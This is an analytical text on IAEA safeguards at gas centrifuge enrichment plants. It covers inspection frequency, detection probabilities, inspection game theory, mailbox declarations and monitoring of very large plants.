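The most damaging known leak of centrifuge technology came through an employee. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the first half of the 1970s for FDO, a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He helped translate German design documents, visited Almelo, and took the knowledge to Pakistan, which used it to build a centrifuge programme for weapons. Squassoni and Fite note that Khan admitted in 2004 to supplying enrichment technology and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In the late 1980s, former employees of a German centrifuge contractor also sold design information to Iraq.

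Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, five years before the HSP began, so his case does not test its rules, but it does show what a serious leak required. He had the drawings, the training to understand them, and years to learn how engineers solved the problems that the drawings left out. An inspector under the 1983 terms gets a few hours beside closed casings and has no reason to see a rotor drawing. The technology holders' employees and suppliers were a much greater danger than the inspectors, and the HSP did not address that danger.

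There appears to be no publicly documented case of a centrifuge design leaking through an IAEA inspection. This is fairly good evidence about leaks to weapons programmes, because investigators have examined the centrifuges of Iraq, Libya and Iran and traced the designs to employees and to Khan's network. They would have had a reasonable chance of noticing if an inspector had been an important source.

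It is much weaker evidence about leaks to commercial rivals. Nobody takes a competitor's centrifuge apart to see whether an idea came from Almelo, and a company that learned another's output per machine might only adjust its research plans. The operator whose information leaked might never know. If it did find out, the operator, its government and the IAEA would all have reasons to keep the leak quiet.

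Suppose inspectors made eight entries a year at each of four plants for thirty years, or 960 entries. If each entry has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of no leaks is about e^(−960p), which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 1 in 320. If every leak became public, a record with no known leaks would be evidence against any higher rate. If only one leak in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 32, or about 30 leaks in total.

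The operators' behaviour is better evidence, because they know things the public does not. After about a decade of entries, the British, Dutch and German plants accepted environmental sampling, and Britain also accepted continuous monitors. Urenco later agreed to host the IAEA's training base at Capenhurst. Companies that believed they had lost important secrets to inspectors would probably have resisted all of this. They could be mistaken about that, however, and Gronau did decline the continuous monitors.

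Other confidential IAEA information does leak, often through governments. In the 1990s, European legislators leaked a memorandum by the IAEA's former head of safeguards, Bruno Pellaud, about the difficulty of introducing new verification technology at Urenco's plants. In June 2026, the Associated Press saw a report on Iran that the IAEA had circulated to member states, according to Ynetnews. Iran's foreign ministry complains that such reports repeatedly reach Western media before their release, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026), and this complaint has some support. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports a more serious but unproven allegation by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that the IAEA's Director General passed information to the country's enemies.

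None of these cases involved the design of a centrifuge. The IAEA's reports on Iran nevertheless contain details that a commercial operator would not want in print. The September 2025 report records 125 full-sized cascades, more than 20,000 centrifuges and the four types in use, and the Board published it eight days after its date. The IAEA was reporting to the Board and the UN Security Council under a special mandate, so this was lawful publication rather than a leak. A state under suspicion can therefore lose much of the privacy that Urenco's plants have.

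Inspectors' secrets can also leak to the operator. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask at upcoming inspections. An operator who obtained the dates of unannounced entries in the same way could clear the hall before each one, and every protection the inspectors had conceded would then weaken the inspections far more.

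## How many entries are enough

The 1983 terms left each plant to set its own number, from 4 to 12 entries a year. More entries raise the chance that an inspector arrives while there is something to find, and a short formula gives that chance.

### The chance of arriving in time

Suppose an operator makes HEU in a cascade hall, and an inspector who entered on any of T days would find evidence of it. The inspectorate draws its entry dates at random from a year of T₀ days. A single entry misses the evidence with probability 1 − T/T₀. If the inspectorate draws r dates independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − T/T₀)^r, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

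P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

In 2006 Boyer and colleagues used this formula to plan searches for unrecorded LEU production, but it works equally well for HEU.

It holds only under generous assumptions. The operator must be unable to predict when inspectors will come, and one entry must give no clue to the date of the next. An inspector who arrives on one of the T days must recognise the evidence. The operator must also be unable to remove that evidence in the two hours before the hall opens, so T includes days when altered pipework is in place but not days when the only evidence is an undeclared cylinder on wheels.

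The table applies the formula to a 365-day year. These are illustrative calculations, not an inspectorate's own figures.

| Evidence visible for | Detection with 4 entries | Detection with 12 entries | Entries needed for 50% | Entries needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 21% | 36 | 119 |
| 30 days | 29% | 64% | 9 | 27 |
| 90 days | 68% | 97% | 3 | 9 |

According to Boyer and colleagues, the IAEA wants to meet its one-month goal for HEU with "high confidence", whereas a 50% chance is enough for LEU. They put no percentage on "high confidence", but it would be strange if it meant 64%, the best chance the 1983 range offers of detecting a 30-day violation. A 90% chance would take 27 entries a year. If the violation were visible for only a week, the same chance would take 119 entries a year, or about one every three days, which no operator would accept.

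The odds of detection improve if a government wants several weapons and has to repeat the violation. With 12 entries a year, an operator who made HEU for 30 days in each of three years would have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. With four entries a year, the chance would be 64%.

### How long a violation stays visible

The visible period depends largely on how much of the plant the operator misuses. Turning the plant's 5% product into a significant quantity of HEU takes about 1,200 SWU. One of the 25-tonne pilot plants at Almelo would have needed about 18 days at full capacity. An operator with a 1,000-tonne plant could finish in 30 days with 1.5% of its machines, or in a week with about 6%. Re-piping the machines beforehand and restoring them afterwards adds to the visible period, so using more machines does not shorten that period proportionally.

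In 2010 Boyer and colleagues concluded that unannounced inspections were workable against HEU production only if making a significant quantity took about 20 to 30 days, which they thought likely only in small plants. This seriously limits the approach, because the commercial plants under inspection were growing.

The HSP's conclusions covered plants that existed, were under construction or were firmly planned at the time. By 1990 researchers were examining whether LFUA would also suit a large future plant, which would have more enrichment capacity and more sensitive information to protect. They ran computer simulations of a model plant's cascades. First they simulated operations unrelated to HEU, so that inspectors would not mistake these for violations. Then they simulated theoretically possible ways of raising the enrichment, identified the main anomalies, and examined LFUA against them.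 The formula depends on this kind of work, because T means little until somebody has established what an inspector would see and for how long.

Inspectors may also fail to recognise evidence of a violation during an entry. If they recognised it only half the time, 12 entries would detect 40% of 30-day violations instead of 64%. Better training or longer visits might then improve detection as much as more entries would.

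Combining entries with scheduled visits has a similar effect. Suppose inspectors make 12 entries a year, eight of them during announced inspections. An operator planning a one-week violation can avoid the announced dates, so only the other four entries could detect it, and the chance of detection falls from 21% to 7%. The announced entries still have some value against slower violations. If one takes place every month, an operator who needs 30 days has to restore the hall partway through and start again.

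Lasting evidence changes the odds of detection most. If a week of HEU production leaves particles that inspectors could still collect over the following 12 weeks, the period in which it can be detected grows from 7 days to about 90, and the chance of detecting it with 12 entries rises from 21% to 97%. Much of that detection would come too late for the one-month goal, even without counting the time the laboratory needs to analyse the swipes.

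If evidence lasts until the next entry, inspectors will find it eventually, and the number of entries determines how soon. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, model this as a game in which an inspectorate and an operator each choose their dates to get the best result against the other. They assume that inspectors make k perfect inspections during the year and that a thorough check at the end finds anything still undetected. The inspectorate can then keep the average time to detection to 365/(k + 1) days, even if the operator observes the inspections and chooses the best time to start cheating. That is 73 days with four inspections and 28 days with 12, the top of the 1983 range, so 12 inspections would roughly meet the one-month goal on average, provided that inspectors could recognise the evidence on the spot.

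When inspections can take place at any time in this game, the inspectorate achieves that result by spacing them evenly, and the operator gains nothing from knowing the dates. Even spacing would work badly for evidence that lasts only a week, because the operator could fit the whole violation between two visits. The best schedule therefore depends on what inspectors expect to find. *Inspections over Time* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2014) adds that the average time to detection is the same whether the inspectorate fixes all its dates at the start of the year or chooses each one after the last inspection, so it can use whichever method is easier to organise.

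### Deterring a violation without being sure to catch it

An inspectorate can prevent violations that it would not be certain to detect. By the definition in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter an operator if breaking the rules offers a smaller expected gain than keeping them. Let d be the gain from an undetected violation and b the loss from a detected one, both compared with obeying the rules. If the chance of detection is P, a violation is worth (1 − P)d − Pb on average. This is negative when

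P > 1 / (1 + b/d)

If the loss from getting caught is three times the gain from success, a detection probability above 25% is enough to deter an operator. Four entries a year achieve that for a 30-day violation. For a one-week violation, even 12 entries a year give only a 21% chance of detection, which would deter an operator only if the loss were nearly four times the gain.

Avenhaus and Krieger derive a similar threshold for an inspectorate and an operator who both plan the whole year in advance. They divide the year into L periods, each as long as the time limit for detection. The inspectorate inspects in k of them, chosen at random, and each inspection has a probability β of missing a violation. The inspectorate can guarantee a detection probability of (1 − β)k/L, and it deters the operator if this exceeds 1/(1 + b/d). With one-month periods and perfect inspections, four entries a year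 give a 33% chance of detection. The earlier formula gives 29%, because entries drawn independently sometimes fall in the same month.

They illustrate the result with a night watchman guarding a museum or a factory. A shift lasts 12 hours, or 48 quarter-hours, and a burglary takes one quarter-hour. If getting caught costs a burglar three times the value of the loot, the watchman needs to make 12 rounds, or one an hour.

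Nobody has figures for what governments gain by cheating or lose by getting caught. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a report for the European Commission's research centre, noted that practitioners had never estimated these values for nuclear inspections. The IAEA and Euratom had instead settled the number of unannounced inspections at EU plants pragmatically. This is understandable, because the loss depends on how other governments would respond, and the gain depends on how badly a government wants a bomb. If an inspectorate used such guesses to set different numbers for the Netherlands and Japan, it would soon be arguing about their motives instead of their plants.

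Deterrence also depends on what the operator believes the inspectorate will do. Inspectors who are confident that they have deterred everyone may skip inspections to save money, and an operator who expects this may cheat. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* describes a remedy called inspector leadership, in which the inspectorate announces its inspection strategy in advance. This can completely deter an operator who would otherwise cheat some of the time. The inspectorate would announce how it chooses inspection dates but keep the dates secret. *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* applies the same idea to plants that make reactor fuel, arguing that the number of random inspections should take into account how much their unpredictability deters cheating.

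### When the year's entries run out

An operator can adjust its plans during the year, because its staff know when inspectors have come and, if the number of entries is fixed, how many remain. If a plant's facility attachment provided for eight entries and the eighth was in September, the operator could expect no more unannounced entries to the cascade hall until the new year, unless the IAEA could justify an extra one.

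Suppose the inspectorate can make one entry in two months, a violation takes a month, and an entry in that month always detects it. The operator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −3 for a detected one, and 0 for obeying. If the operator had to choose a month in advance, the inspectorate could choose its month by coin toss. A violation would then have a 50% chance of detection and an average payoff of −1, so the operator would do better to obey.

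An operator does better if it can see whether inspectors have come before deciding to cheat. If they come in the first month, it can cheat in the second without being caught. The inspectorate can usually save its entry for the second month, but then cheating in the first is less likely to be caught. Its best compromise is to enter in the first month only one time in five. An operator who cheats immediately then gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. One who waits, and cheats only if the inspectors have already come, also averages 0.2. Both values are positive, so the same single entry no longer deters the operator.

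Avenhaus and Krieger prove that if the operator knows the fixed number of inspections and can observe each one, the inspectorate has no strategy that fully deters a violation. The proof holds for any number of periods, assuming perfect inspections and fewer inspections than periods. They also reject the common claim that a cheating operator should wait for the last inspection. An inspectorate that expected this could save its last entry for the end of the year, so the operator would gain nothing by waiting.

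The inspectorate can restore deterrence by fixing only the average number of entries. In the two-month example, it could toss a coin each month to decide whether to enter. It would still make one entry on average, but the operator could not tell from an entry in the first month whether another would follow in the second. The operator would face a 50% chance of detection in either month and would again do better to obey. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares the two arrangements and concludes that the fixed number has no deterrent effect, although the variable one may cost more. Both give the same chance of detecting an operator who is determined to cheat once whatever happens, so the benefit of a variable number is that it can deter operators who are still undecided.

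A variable number of entries is harder to plan for. If the inspectorate held a weekly lottery with odds that gave an average of eight entries a year, there would be more than 12 in about one year in 20. An operator who had agreed to eight might reasonably object, and the inspectorate would need spare staff. As a milder version, the inspectorate could secretly choose at the start of each year whether to make eight or nine entries. The operator would then not know after the eighth entry whether another was coming, though it would know after the ninth that there would be no more that year.

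Another solution is to fix the total number of entries for several plants and keep the division between them secret. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model of several plants, the best strategy is to choose the number at each plant at random. The inspectorate can still budget for a known total, and an operator whose plant has already had many entries cannot be sure that there will be no more. Operators might share their counts, but they would then know only how many entries remained for the whole group. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, study how much effort an inspectorate needs to deter two separate parties when its inspections can miss violations.

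If inspectors make exactly one entry each month, on a random day, the operator knows after each entry that they will not return that month. An operator who starts a 30-day violation just after an entry on the third day has only a 10% chance of meeting the next entry before finishing. In a year of 30-day months, there is a 72% chance that at least one entry falls in the first three days of its month, so an operator willing to wait would probably get such an opportunity.

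### Settling on a number

Every entry takes both sides time and money, and carries some risk of revealing the design. If that risk were one in 1,000 per entry, four entries a year would give an 11% chance of at least one leak over 30 years, and 12 a year would give a 30% chance. These figures probably overstate the difference, because repeat visits reveal less, but an operator still has good reason to consider how the risk adds up over decades.

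False alarms are another burden, even for an operator who obeys every rule. They can weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive.

Each further entry in a year adds less to the chance of detection. For a 30-day violation, the first entry adds 8 percentage points and the twelfth adds 3. An honest operator gets little direct benefit from these entries, because they mainly reassure other countries. The inspectorate will therefore tend to ask for a number near the top of the range, and the operator will tend to offer one near the bottom.

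The two sides could make progress by discussing the parts of the formula before the number of entries. Their engineers would list the ways of making HEU at the plant and estimate how long each would leave evidence that survived the two-hour delay. They would then estimate how often an inspector would recognise that evidence. Suppose they agreed on 30 days for the first estimate and 80% for the second.

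The inspectorate would next have to choose a target detection probability. For checks on declared uranium, Boyer and colleagues in 2010 used 50% in states with an ordinary safeguards agreement and 20% in states that had also accepted the Additional Protocol. Applying those targets to the hall would require 11 entries for 50% and four for 20%. These entry counts happen to span almost the whole 1983 range, although both targets are well below "high confidence".

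If the inspectorate wanted a 50% chance of detection but the operator would accept only six entries a year, the chance would be about 33%. The operator could make up the difference by letting inspectors seal the pipe connections a violator would have to work on. A broken seal might stay noticeable after the operator had restored the pipes. If this extended the period in which a violation was visible from 30 days to 50, six entries would be enough for a 50% chance. The operator would have five fewer visits a year, and the inspectorate would have to accept that some detections came after the one-month limit.

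The parties would still have to agree whether the number was a minimum or a maximum. A minimum commits the inspectorate to keep coming, which helps deterrence. With a maximum, the operator knows when the year's visits are over. An attachment that set a minimum of four entries a year and an average of six over several years would give the operator a reasonable idea of the burden without revealing in any year that the last visit had taken place.

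## Production the 1983 terms did not cover

Inspecting the cascade hall more often would do little against an operator who enriches unrecorded uranium to an ordinary fuel grade. The pipes would match the drawings, the gas would test below 20% enrichment, and swipe samples would show only the declared enrichment. The accounts would still balance because the uranium was never entered in them.

In 2006 Boyer and colleagues wrote that the HSP had not addressed undeclared feed. The IAEA still had no specific measure at centrifuge plants for detecting it or the product and tails that came from it.

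### How the gap arose

Undeclared LEU is most dangerous when it can feed a second, secret plant, because a plant that starts from uranium enriched to 5% needs only about a quarter of the capacity it would need with natural uranium. Starting from 3.5%, it needs about a third, according to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009).

The amounts involved are small compared with a commercial plant's normal throughput. Making a significant quantity of 5% LEU takes about 19 tonnes of natural uranium, with tails at 0.34%. According to figures Boyer and colleagues gave in 2010, a 1,000-tonne plant receives about 234 feed cylinders a year. Two or three additional cylinders would hold the 19 tonnes.

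Boyer and colleagues do not say whether the HSP participants refused to discuss undeclared feed or left it aside. Either is plausible, given the participants' dispute over undeclared activities. Governments that rejected searches for such activities could still accept hall entries as checks on the declared design. It would have been harder for them to describe a search for unrecorded cylinders that way, because its purpose would be to find material the state had not reported. The division of labour may also have contributed, since unrecorded LEU fitted neither Team 3's work on declared uranium nor Team 4's on access to the cascades.

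By 2005 the question was less divisive. The discoveries in Iraq had led to the reforms of the 1990s. John Carlson, who chaired the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, described the change at a symposium in October 2006. According to the proceedings, *Addressing Verification Challenges* (IAEA, 2007), he said that member states now expected the IAEA to reach conclusions about undeclared as well as declared material and activities, although they still argued about inspectors' authority. Iran's secret centrifuge programme had also come to light, so a hidden plant that could finish enriching LEU was no longer hypothetical.

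In April 2005, the IAEA held a technical meeting in Vienna on verifying enrichment. According to Boyer and colleagues, this was the first time the agency had seriously addressed the timely detection of LEU made from undeclared feed. *Inspector's Assessment of the New Model Safeguards Approach for Enrichment Plants* (Curtis and Durst, 2007) reports that participants considered where the HSP approach needed strengthening and whether useful techniques already existed.

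### Committing the operator to a record

In May 1984 David Gordon and J. B. Sanborn, of the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States, proposed a useful technique for checking declared uranium at the planned Portsmouth centrifuge plant. It requires the operator to commit to a record before anyone at the plant knows when inspectors will come. Gordon later co-wrote the 2006 study, which extended the technique to undeclared uranium.

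Every day, the operator enters the accounts for the plant's feed, product and tails cylinders in a tamper-resistant computer called the mailbox. The operator then keeps each cylinder on site for an agreed holding time before feeding it to the cascades or shipping it. Without a holding time, a cylinder with a false entry could arrive and leave between two inspections.

The IAEA picks inspection dates at random and gives little or no notice. On arrival, the inspectors open the mailbox, read what the operator declared for that day, and choose cylinders to weigh, check with radiation measurements, or sample for laboratory analysis. The operator can no longer correct a false weight entered the week before.

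These steps test declared cylinders. To find undeclared ones, Boyer and colleagues added a second set of entries covering the stations where the plant feeds gas into the cascades and draws it off. The operator would record, in near real time, each cylinder's identification number, station, full and empty weights, and nominal enrichment, and when staff connected and disconnected it. Inspectors could then go to the stations and compare the attached cylinders with the list. A cylinder missing from the list would be a clear discrepancy, and much easier to recognise than an extra flange in a hall full of pipes.

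If the cameras that Boyer and colleagues proposed for the stations ran all the time, rather than only from the start of an inspection, the IAEA could also use the video to check the declared number of connected cylinders day by day and to look for unusual maintenance work around the stations. The drawback is that the cameras would continuously record part of the plant's operations.

The method requires relatively little new access. The feed and withdrawal stations are outside the cascade hall, so inspectors can check them without seeing a centrifuge. But anyone who has the weights and connection times of every cylinder from the mailbox can work out how fast the plant is producing, which operators have reason to keep from competitors.

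It may also have helped that, with the mailbox, inspectors look for unreported uranium by checking the operator's own statement. A government that disliked inspectors hunting for undeclared material could still accept them confirming a list. The HSP had got around the same disagreement in much the same way.

Inspectors already had experience with parts of the system. The IAEA had used mailbox declarations to verify declared uranium at factories that make reactor fuel, and in the 1990s it used a mailbox at Portsmouth's older gaseous diffusion plant, where the United States was blending down HEU. Presentations at the October 2006 symposium described random inspections at a Spanish fuel factory and their successful introduction at Japanese power reactors in 2004 and fuel factories in 2005. This experience suggested that the routine could work, but it provided less evidence about whether inspectors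 could find undeclared cylinders at an enrichment plant.

### The Brookhaven calculations

The 2006 study made two separate calculations for the same model plant. The plant had a capacity of 1,000 tonnes SWU a year and enriched natural uranium to 5%, with tails at 0.34%.

The first calculation concerned false declarations about recorded cylinders. Boyer and colleagues looked for combinations of inspection frequency and holding time that would give about a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity. The table's last column multiplies the number of inspections by their assumed length.

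| Random inspections a year | Holding time | Length of each inspection | Days of inspection a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 30 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 42 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 36 |

The existing system had 11 scheduled interim inspections and one annual stocktaking, with a nominal holding time of 30 days.

Gordon and Sanborn's method multiplies the chance that a false cylinder is on site during an inspection by the chance that inspectors then select it. Leaving out a rounding step, their formula is

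P = P_G × N × (T₁ + nT₂ + T₃) / 365

Here N is the number of inspections a year, T₁ the holding time, T₂ the time to fill or empty a cylinder, T₃ the length of an inspection, and n the number of cylinders the operator must falsify to obtain a significant quantity. P_G is the chance that inspectors select a false cylinder that is on site. A plant of this size fills about 118 product cylinders a year, or one every three days, and the operator would have to falsify two of them to obtain a significant quantity. With 14 inspections and a 14-day holding time, the chance that a false cylinder is on site during an inspection is about 0.88, or 0.83 with the rounding. The inspectors would then need a 60% chance of selecting it to have a 50% chance overall. The study mostly used values of P_G between 60 and 80%.

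A second method, which H. Nishimura had developed at the Japanese company Nuclear Fuel Industries, gave similar results. Both methods required more radiation measurements than the existing system but about the same number of laboratory samples. This limited the extra time and expense, because radiation measurements take inspectors less time than sampling, and laboratory analysis is slow and expensive.

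With six inspections, the IAEA travels less, but the operator must keep cylinders for more than a month. With 18, the operator can release them after 11 days, but the IAEA must make more trips than it would like. Boyer and colleagues thought both sides could work comfortably with 10 to 14. At 14, the operator would have four or five finished product cylinders waiting at any time, compared with about ten under the 30-day rule. The IAEA had sometimes made extra visits at an operator's request so that a shipment could leave on schedule, and shorter holding times might make those visits unnecessary.

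For the second calculation, on undeclared feed, Boyer and colleagues assumed that the operator had understated the plant's capacity by 20% and used the hidden part to make unrecorded LEU. This would yield 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day, enough for a significant quantity in 19 days. Undeclared cylinders would be attached at the stations during those days, which the operator could choose from the 351 days a year outside the 14-day annual stocktaking. Under the probability formula for random visits, 13 inspections a year give slightly more than a 50% chance of arriving on one of the 19 days, and 12 give slightly less.

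The figure of 13 inspections depends heavily on the assumption that the operator uses 20% of capacity. If the operator used 10%, the work would take 37 days and seven inspections would be enough. At 40%, it would take about ten days and the IAEA would need 24. Boyer and colleagues considered it unlikely that an operator would devote the whole plant to undeclared production, but they gave no particular reason for choosing 20%. An operator who wanted two significant quantities would run a greater risk, because at 20% of capacity the cylinders would be exposed for about 38 days and 13 inspections would have a 77% chance of finding them.

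Boyer and colleagues put the IAEA's existing visits at up to 17 to 21 a year for each plant, "without any capability to detect undeclared LEU production". (Their total seems to be the 11 interim inspections plus 6 to 10 separate hall entries. Adding the annual stocktaking would make it 18 to 22.) They proposed 15 trips a year instead, keeping the stocktaking and replacing the interim inspections with 14 random ones, during which inspectors could also make their hall entries.

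Combining the two weakens the search for HEU when inspections are announced, but would not when they are random, because an entry during a random inspection is as unpredictable as one on a separate trip. With 14 random inspections a year, the IAEA could also make any number of entries within the 1983 range. Boyer and colleagues described the total effort as equal to the existing one or not much more, presumably because each random inspection would have more to cover.

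### The model approach and the trial at Gronau

The IAEA was meanwhile drafting a model approach for enrichment plants. Its advisory group on safeguards reviewed and endorsed an early version in December 2005. In July 2006 Boyer and colleagues still referred to a draft, and in 2007 Curtis and Durst wrote that the proposed changes had been neither clarified nor approved. The approach took shape over several years, though people in the field often date it to 2006.

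It kept most of what the HSP had agreed in 1983, but added random inspections and mailbox declarations and explicitly tasked inspectors with detecting undeclared LEU. Curtis and Durst note that the IAEA could apply it together with traditional safeguards. In 2009, Boyer and colleagues wrote that the IAEA was still using the HSP's basic approach with some enhancements. They expected random LFUA-style entries to the cascade halls to continue, alongside closer checks on the uranium going in and out. None of these changes required the parties to renegotiate the two-hour rule or the range of entries agreed in 1983.

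The IAEA had written the model for plants under ordinary safeguards. States that have also accepted the Additional Protocol, and about which the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, can qualify for a lighter regime called integrated safeguards. Curtis and Durst left that case out as more complicated. It would matter in Europe, where the IAEA was working to bring most EU members under the lighter regime by 2008, because a government that had just qualified for fewer inspections would need persuading to accept a new kind.

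Urenco agreed to try the mailbox at Gronau. Peter Friend of Urenco, Johan Dackner of Euratom and two colleagues presented the results in July 2008. According to Boyer and colleagues, two of whom worked at the IAEA, the trial showed that the concept works. This is good evidence that a commercial plant's staff can keep the declarations up to date and that inspectors can work with them. The trial could not test the 50% detection probability, because a plant that follows the rules has no undeclared cylinders to find.

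The mailbox's success at Gronau did not lead to quick adoption. At the end of 2009, inspectors at centrifuge plants were still checking the flow of uranium on regular, scheduled visits. *Overview of Conducted Field Trials at URENCO* (Veldhof, 2014) lists the mailbox among trials of which some had led to practical use and others were still under development. Urenco takes part in such trials voluntarily and within limits set by production, security and its own computing rules. Veldhof gives three possible reasons for agreeing to a trial: a direct benefit to the plant, less inspection work for the operator, or an obvious improvement in safeguards. The mailbox could plausibly reduce the operator's inspection work through shorter holding times and fewer trips, but only if the IAEA gave up its scheduled visits in return.

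An earlier instrument, the continuous enrichment monitor, had a similar history. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) reported tests of it at both Capenhurst and Almelo, but apparently only Capenhurst went on to use it.

### What operators and inspectors made of it

Urenco hosted a conference on centrifuge plant safeguards in Chester, near its Capenhurst plant, from 30 November to 3 December 2009. The 77 delegates came from 13 countries and included 23 staff from centrifuge plants, including plants in Brazil and China, and 13 people from the IAEA, Euratom and ABACC. *URENCO Conference on GCEP Safeguards, held in December 2009* (Friend) is the host company's account of their views, but it records a good deal of disagreement, and the four working groups had outside chairmen, including Brian Boyer, the lead author of the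 2006 study.

All the groups agreed that sound accounts, verified by inspectors, were the foundation of the system. They also agreed that inspectors' physical presence was invaluable, and that no new technique should come into use without a full-scale trial at a working plant. They wanted a worldwide standard for numbering and marking uranium cylinders. A mailbox list is only useful if inspectors can be sure which cylinder each entry refers to.

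Supporters of random inspections argued that their deterrent effect would allow fewer visits and so reduce costs. Opponents pointed out that well-planned, scheduled visits let inspectors verify the whole year's flow of uranium, while random ones cover only part of it. Some also expected random inspections to be messy and waste a lot of time on site. Friend describes the disagreement as philosophical.

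The choice between scheduled and random visits depends partly on which violation worries people more. Scheduled visits cover the declared cylinders better, and by the Brookhaven figures, random inspections would miss some false ones. But even full coverage of the declared cylinders would not catch undeclared ones that the operator removes before a visit on a known date. If undeclared feed is a serious concern, at least some visits have to be unpredictable. The complaint about wasted time is more practical, and an inspectorate could reduce the waste by arriving at random but keeping each visit's tasks the same.

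Several delegates suggested timing unannounced inspections according to information the inspectorates receive, instead of at random. This could put inspectors at the plant when it matters most, but an operator who learned what triggered a visit could avoid the triggers, so some randomness would still be useful. Another idea that attracted interest was to use the operator's continuous weighing data to count the cylinders fed to the plant.

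Operators also had older worries. Employees of Euratom and the enrichment companies need security clearance from their host country, but IAEA employees do not, and some delegates asked how anyone could trust uncleared people with sensitive information. Others complained that about three quarters of the world's enrichment capacity was in nuclear-weapon states and outside international safeguards. A new inspection measure would add to that imbalance, and the HSP's promise of equal treatment bound only its six governments.

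Some delegates also argued for a limit on how thoroughly inspectors check a declared plant, since beyond some point a government that wanted a weapon would build a secret plant instead. This is a reasonable objection to ever more intensive searches for HEU in the cascade hall. It is a weaker objection to the mailbox, because without undeclared LEU the secret plant would have to be much larger and would need its own supply of natural uranium.

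## Very large plants and continuous data

The HSP assumed plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes SWU a year, and the Brookhaven study of random inspections used a model plant of that size. By 2010 operators were running or building much larger ones. Boyer and colleagues listed capacities of 2,750 tonnes at Gronau, 4,400 at Almelo and 5,000 at Capenhurst, with 8,200 planned for Georges Besse II in France.

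### What changes with size

No scale or enrichment measurement is exact, so an annual material balance always contains some error. At an enrichment plant, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% of the uranium-235 processed, the lowest figure it uses for any plant that handles nuclear material in loose form. This percentage is the same for larger plants, but a significant quantity (SQ) of LEU is always 75 kg of uranium-235, so the error amounts to more SQs at a larger plant. In 2010, Boyer and colleagues worked out the consequences for five model plants.

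| Capacity (tonnes SWU a year) | Product (SQ a year) | Standard error of the yearly balance (SQ) | Laboratory samples needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 0.35 | 38 |
| 3,000 | 283 | 1.0 | 116 |
| 6,000 | 567 | 2.0 | 230 |
| 9,000 | 850 | 2.9 | 345 |

The IAEA sets its alarm for a diversion at three standard errors of the material balance, which keeps false alarms rare. A loss of that size has a 50% chance of triggering the alarm. Three standard errors is half an SQ at the 500-tonne plant and almost nine SQ at the 9,000-tonne plant. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the loss of a single SQ would trigger the alarm almost every time at the smaller plant and about once in 250 times at the larger one.

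Inspectors also weigh and sample individual cylinders. Plant size doesn't make a false cylinder harder to identify when it is checked, but a larger plant has more cylinders to check. To keep a 50% chance of detection, an inspector making monthly visits to the largest model plant would have to take nearly 30 samples each time, with the operator's help, and the laboratory results could take months.

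Random inspections also become less practical at very large plants. The Brookhaven study's figure of 13 inspections a year was based on an operator misusing a fifth of a 1,000-tonne plant. Misusing the same share of a 3,000-tonne plant would produce an SQ of unrecorded LEU in about a week, and the same formula gives 35 inspections a year. Boyer and colleagues put the number for large plants at 30 to 40 a year or more, and remarked that this would hardly differ from having an inspector live at the plant.

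Inspectors also have less time to find HEU. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, considered a 4,000-tonne plant with eight equal units. They concluded that an operator who misused one unit, while the other seven went on making reactor fuel, could produce 17 SQ of weapons-grade uranium a month. They assumed that the plant starts with ten days' stored product, and they left out preparation time, which they thought might take days. They offered such scenarios only as a rough guide, but even at a quarter of that rate the plant would exceed one SQ within the one-month timeliness goal.

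Under the 1983 terms, twelve entries a year would give a 64% chance of finding a violation that stayed visible for 30 days. That was reasonable when a month's violation produced enough material for one bomb. At 17 SQ a month, a plant could already have produced enough for four bombs if an inspector arrived a week after production began.

### Measuring between visits

More frequent entries would help, but operators had capped them for good reasons. The alternative is to install instruments that keep measuring after the inspectors leave. Operators already have many of the necessary sensors. At the feed and withdrawal stations, load cells under each cylinder turn its weight into an electrical signal, so staff can see how fast it is emptying or filling.

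Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues (2010) described in *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* how inspectors could use these weights to judge whether a plant was running normally, and how the method could help against each of the known ways of diverting uranium. They also expected practical difficulties between inspectorates and operators. Such difficulties had already appeared at the Chester conference in December 2009, where Urenco officials objected that load-cell data were proprietary. Boyer and colleagues thought the objection might block the idea. They suggested that inspectors could at least use the cells to count cylinders and tell full ones from empty ones, which would be a better check on undeclared LEU than the existing one.

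They also calculated how many laboratory samples more accurate unattended instruments might avoid. The 9,000-tonne plant would need 58 a year instead of 345 if an improved enrichment monitor on the pipes, then still under development, met its designers' target and inspectors could use the operator's own scales.

By 2016 the IAEA had begun to deploy an online enrichment monitor, which combines a gamma-ray detector with temperature and pressure sensors. It used the monitor to check Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Goldston and colleagues wanted these monitors on the feed, product and tails pipes of every unit, for a total of 24 in their model plant. With load cells, the monitors would let the IAEA balance each unit's uranium in near real time. Other instruments would check cylinders entering and leaving the plant.

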